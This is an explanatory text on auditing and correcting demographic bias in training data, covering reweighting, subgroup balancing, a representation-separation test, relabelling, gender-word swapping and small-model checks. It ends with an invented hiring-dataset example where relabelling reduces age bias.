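Reweighing the data gives every group the same rate of positive labels. Suppose 20% of patients belong to group A, in which 13.5% have a disease, and the rest belong to group B, in which 10% have it. Overall, 10.7% of patients are ill. Each ill patient in group A gets a weight of (0.2 × 0.107) / (0.2 × 0.135), or 0.79, and each healthy one gets 1.03. Group A's disease rate in the weighted data is therefore 10.7%, so a model trained on that data will underestimate the group's risk.

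Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues simulated this case 3,000 times in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). With reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of ill patients in group A instead of 30.7%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for group A rather than better results for group B. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a team that checked only accuracy and the gap would have considered the reweighting a success.

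Small groups lose most because the overall rate is close to the larger group's rate. When the higher-risk group was the majority, its rate of missed cases rose by only 2 points. The pattern held for six kinds of model. With one of them, reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points where there had been almost none.

The same weights can help if the recorded difference between groups is false. In an example from Ionescu and colleagues, members of some ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so medical records undercount their cases. Reweighting moves their predicted risk in the right direction but does not identify the patients doctors missed. Before using such weights, a team needs to find out why the groups' label rates differ.

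### How much a group's share matters

Balancing a dataset assumes that a model performs better for a group when that group makes up more of the training data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* tested this on four datasets: coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. The researchers trained a model on part of each dataset. For each attribute, such as sex or type of scan, they then fine-tuned that model on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

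They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy. The slopes ranged from zero to about 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from nothing to everything. These are some of the results when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, averaged over the two groups for each attribute:

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---:|
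| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Age | 4.9 |
| Comments | Mentions race or not | 3.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or not | −0.3 |

Random splits of the data produced changes of up to one point in either direction, so the changes in the last three rows are close to zero. Sex mattered for skin lesions but not for chest X-rays, so a team can't assume that a result for an attribute in one task will hold in another.

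Three common explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit: scarcity in the original training data, low accuracy under the original model, and unbalanced labels. For the comments, low starting accuracy and unbalanced labels both predicted the benefit very well, with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. Starting accuracy also had some predictive value for the X-rays, but none of the three explanations worked for the skin lesions.

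### The separation test

The researchers found a better predictor in how differently the pretrained model represents the groups. Inside a model, each example becomes a list of numbers, and the last layer turns that list into a prediction. The test measures how far apart two groups' numbers are, in five steps:

1. Run examples from both groups through the pretrained model, and save the list of numbers that reaches the last layer (1,024 numbers per image in the X-ray model).
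2. Separate the examples by their true label, so that ill patients are compared only with ill patients.
3. For each position in the list, sort each group's values into 50 bins and record the share in each bin.
4. Calculate the total variation distance between the two groups' shares (half the sum of the differences, as in Hadfield and Konya's index).
5. Average the result over all positions and both labels.

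A distance of 0 means that the groups look identical, and 1 means that their values never fall in the same bin.

The paper supports the test with a theorem about models in which only the last layer is retrained. The theorem assumes that, among people with the same label, the distance between the two groups is at most ε. If two versions of the model are trained on data with different group shares, their accuracy for either group can then differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.03 and the overall accuracies are 80% and 80.5%, neither group's accuracy can differ by more than 6.5 percentage points.

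The reason is that the last layer receives only those numbers. If the numbers for ill men and ill women are almost the same, any rule the layer learns will treat the two groups almost alike, whichever sex supplied the examples.

In practice, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training data. In two large models, each already trained on more than a million medical images, the type of scan separated the images most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As the test predicted, giving both types of scan an equal share raised accuracy by about two to three points, while balancing sex or race had little effect. In a further experiment, training a model to keep the groups closer together removed its sensitivity to their shares, but also lowered its overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%.

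Under the theorem, groups that are close together can't gain much from a change in shares, but groups that are far apart may or may not gain. The practical test is weaker than the theorem because it examines one position in the list at a time. It would understate the distance between two groups that match at every position but differ in how the numbers combine. Small samples inflate the estimate. In the skin data, where the smallest group had 60 people, even random splits scored above 0.25, which puts the theorem's limit above 50 points, too high to be useful. An auditor should always run the test on random splits of the same sizes for comparison.

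The test also can't detect bad labels, and its result applies only to the groups as defined. A result for "White" and "non-White" patients doesn't rule out a difference between Black and Asian patients. The researchers warn that companies could misuse the method to justify spending nothing on data from marginalised groups. A low score is a reason to spend that money on reducing a badly served group's error rate through better labels or features.

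### Sex and age in skin-lesion data

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that a remedy can work for one attribute and fail for another in the same patients. The researchers built training sets with seven mixes of men and women and three mixes of ages, each with as many malignant lesions as benign ones. To get exact mixes, they used linear programming, which finds the largest selection that meets several ratios at once. Random sampling would have discarded or duplicated more of the rare cases.

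The gap in performance between men and women mostly depended on their shares of the training data. An ordinary model did better on men when the training data was mostly male, and about equally well on both sexes when it was balanced or mostly female. It did somewhat better on women only when the data contained no men.

For age, by contrast, models did best on patients aged 50 or under and generally worse on older ones, whichever ages dominated the training set. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin, a problem that more photographs of older patients would only partly overcome. Their experiment can't show whether this is right, because the mostly older training set had 2,348 images, half as many as the mostly younger one. Malignant lesions in the youngest group also came mainly from patients near 50, so a model could have scored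 well there partly by recognising age.

Every model did much worse on smartphone photographs from Brazil, and the sex mix had less effect there. Balancing the patients did not prevent the drop in performance on images from a different camera.

### Relabelling

Relabelling is the only way to fix labels that are systematically wrong. If the label measures the wrong thing, as medical cost did in the health-care case, the team needs to choose a new target, because more careful annotation won't help. If the target is right but annotators applied it unevenly, new annotators can relabel the examples without seeing the old labels or, where possible, which group each person belongs to. They should relabel a sample from every group, because correcting only one group's labels would make "qualified" or "offensive" mean something different for that group.

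*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer resources. It generates pairs of similar records that a model treats differently, gives both records in each pair the same label, and retrains the model on them. Accuracy and AUC generally fell after retraining. Such a drop is hard to interpret when the test set contains the old labels, because a model that stops copying a prejudice will seem to make more mistakes. A team using this method therefore has to relabel the test set to the same standard as the retraining data.

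### Breaking an association

The usual way to balance gender in text is to swap gendered words and keep both versions. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), "the guy programmed at his computer" is matched with a sentence about a woman at her computer, so that programming appears equally often with men and women. Automatic swapping can produce nonsense, such as a man giving birth, and it is harder in languages where adjectives and verbs change with gender.

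Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, applied this swapping to the whole training text of a small language model, which made the text 59% longer. A model trained on the original text picked up stereotypes early in training. Bias stayed clearly lower in the model trained on the longer text, but that model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first and needed longer training to nearly catch up. When the researchers instead added the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences, learning suffered just as much and bias barely fell. The slower start therefore probably came from the repetition, and the lower bias from the swapping.

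Swapping affects only the text an auditor chooses to change. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, then retrained a model on them. They conclude that current ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases. A stereotype about nurses, for example, may also come from documents about hospitals that never use the word "nurse".

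Removing toxic text from the training data also makes models worse at recognising it, which matters if the model will moderate a forum. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* confirms this finding from earlier work.

### Narrowing the use or rejecting the dataset

Sometimes a dataset is sound for fewer people or purposes than the team planned. The clinic's mole photographs, for instance, could train a tool for sorting that clinic's referrals but not a phone app for the public. Narrowing the use is quick and honest about the data's limits, but it works only if something enforces it, such as software that rejects photographs from phones. It also leaves the excluded people without the service, which may itself be discrimination if they share a protected attribute.

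Rejecting a dataset makes sense when no practical change could make it trustworthy. If every cancer image comes from one hospital and every healthy image from another, no weighting can separate the disease from the hospital, because neither hospital supplied both kinds of image. Rejection also makes sense if annotators can't agree on what the label means, or if the people in the data never consented to a use that requires their consent. A team should decide before the audit what would make it reject the dataset, because rejecting it gets harder after months of work.

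### Confirming the change with a small model

Nobody can yet calculate what a change in data will do to a model. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models develop during training, describes attempts to make models fairer as trial and error. So before training the intended model, a team should train two small models, one on the old data and one on the changed data, with the same design and number of training steps. It should repeat both runs from several random starting points, because results differ even between runs on identical data. If the change altered the dataset's size, the team should also train a small model on the old data with the same number of examples added or removed at random, to show whether size alone explains the result.

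The team then compares each group's errors on a separate test set that the changes never touched. Since both models face the same people, the number of people needed from a group is roughly

n = 7.84 × D / d²

Here d is the net fall in the group's error rate that the team wants to detect, and D is the share of the group for whom exactly one of the two models is right. A sample of the size the formula gives has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d at the usual 5% significance level. If the new data fixes errors for 7% of the group and causes new ones for 2%, D is 0.09 and d is 0.05, so the test needs about 280 people from that group. Detecting a net fall of two percentage points with the same D would take about 1,760 people.

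Testing a change on a small model takes less processor time, but the results are an imperfect guide to how a larger model will respond. Trhlik and colleagues cut the processor time for an experiment from over 500 hours to about 30 by using a small model in place of BERT. A handful of bias-reduction methods affected the two models in very similar ways, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure overstates the similarity, because it is calculated for the combination of bias and performance on which the two models agree best.

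A model's size can also affect its bias. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters made more assumptions about people's gender than one with 160 million, even when the text didn't specify it. They also found that bias can appear suddenly during training. Testing models of two sizes at several points in training is therefore safer than testing one small model only after training, but the team still has to repeat the comparison on the intended model.

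### A worked decision: an invented hiring dataset

In this invented example, a company wants a model to choose which applicants for call-centre jobs to interview. It has 10,000 past applications, each labelled with whether a manager invited the applicant. The audit finds that 600 applicants (6%) were aged 50 or over, compared with 18% of current applicants. Managers invited 30% of the younger applicants and 15% of the older ones.

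The company asks outside recruiters to read 200 applications from each age group against written criteria, with ages and dates hidden. They judge 32% of the younger applicants and 30% of the older ones to be qualified, so the managers' decisions are a poor record of who was qualified, at least among older applicants.

This rules out both adding older applicants and reweighting the data. Raising older applicants' share to 18% would take about 1,460 more of them, and managers would presumably label them the same way. Reweighting would give each of the 90 older people whom managers invited a weight of 1.94. This would equalise the invitation rates, but the model would still learn from the older people managers happened to like, and the data still wouldn't show whom they had wrongly rejected.

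The company chooses to relabel. Two recruiters each read all 600 older applications and a random 2,400 of the younger ones, which takes 500 hours in total at five minutes per reading. The company had agreed to reject the dataset if the recruiters' labels were inconsistent, but the labels agree well (kappa = 0.7). It drops the other 7,000 applications, so older people now make up 20% of the training data. The separation test on the language model it plans to fine-tune gives 0.06 for age and 0.05 for random splits of the same sizes, so increasing older people's share further would probably achieve little.

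For the test set, recruiters label 800 recent applications, half of them from older people. The company then trains small models on the old and new datasets:

| | Managers' labels | Recruiters' labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified older applicants rejected | 48 of 120 (40%) | 26 of 120 (22%) |
| Qualified younger applicants rejected | 23 of 128 (18%) | 24 of 128 (19%) |
| Unqualified older applicants selected | 17 of 280 (6%) | 25 of 280 (9%) |
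| Unqualified younger applicants selected | 27 of 272 (10%) | 26 of 272 (10%) |

Among the 120 qualified older applicants, the new model corrects 27 wrongful rejections and introduces five new ones. By the formula above, 62 people would have been enough to detect a change of that size. A model trained on the same 3,000 applications with the managers' labels does about as badly as the one trained on all 10,000, so the improvement comes from changing the labels, not from using a smaller dataset.

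The remaining three-point gap is less certain because each group has so few qualified people. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in older applicants' favour to 13 points against them. The company goes ahead with the relabelled data, but plans to test the finished model on another 800 applications before using it to reject anyone. It also turns down a request to use the model for warehouse jobs, because the dataset has no warehouse applications. Only 14 applicants had disclosed a disability, too few to test, so the company lets any applicant ask for a person to read their application instead.
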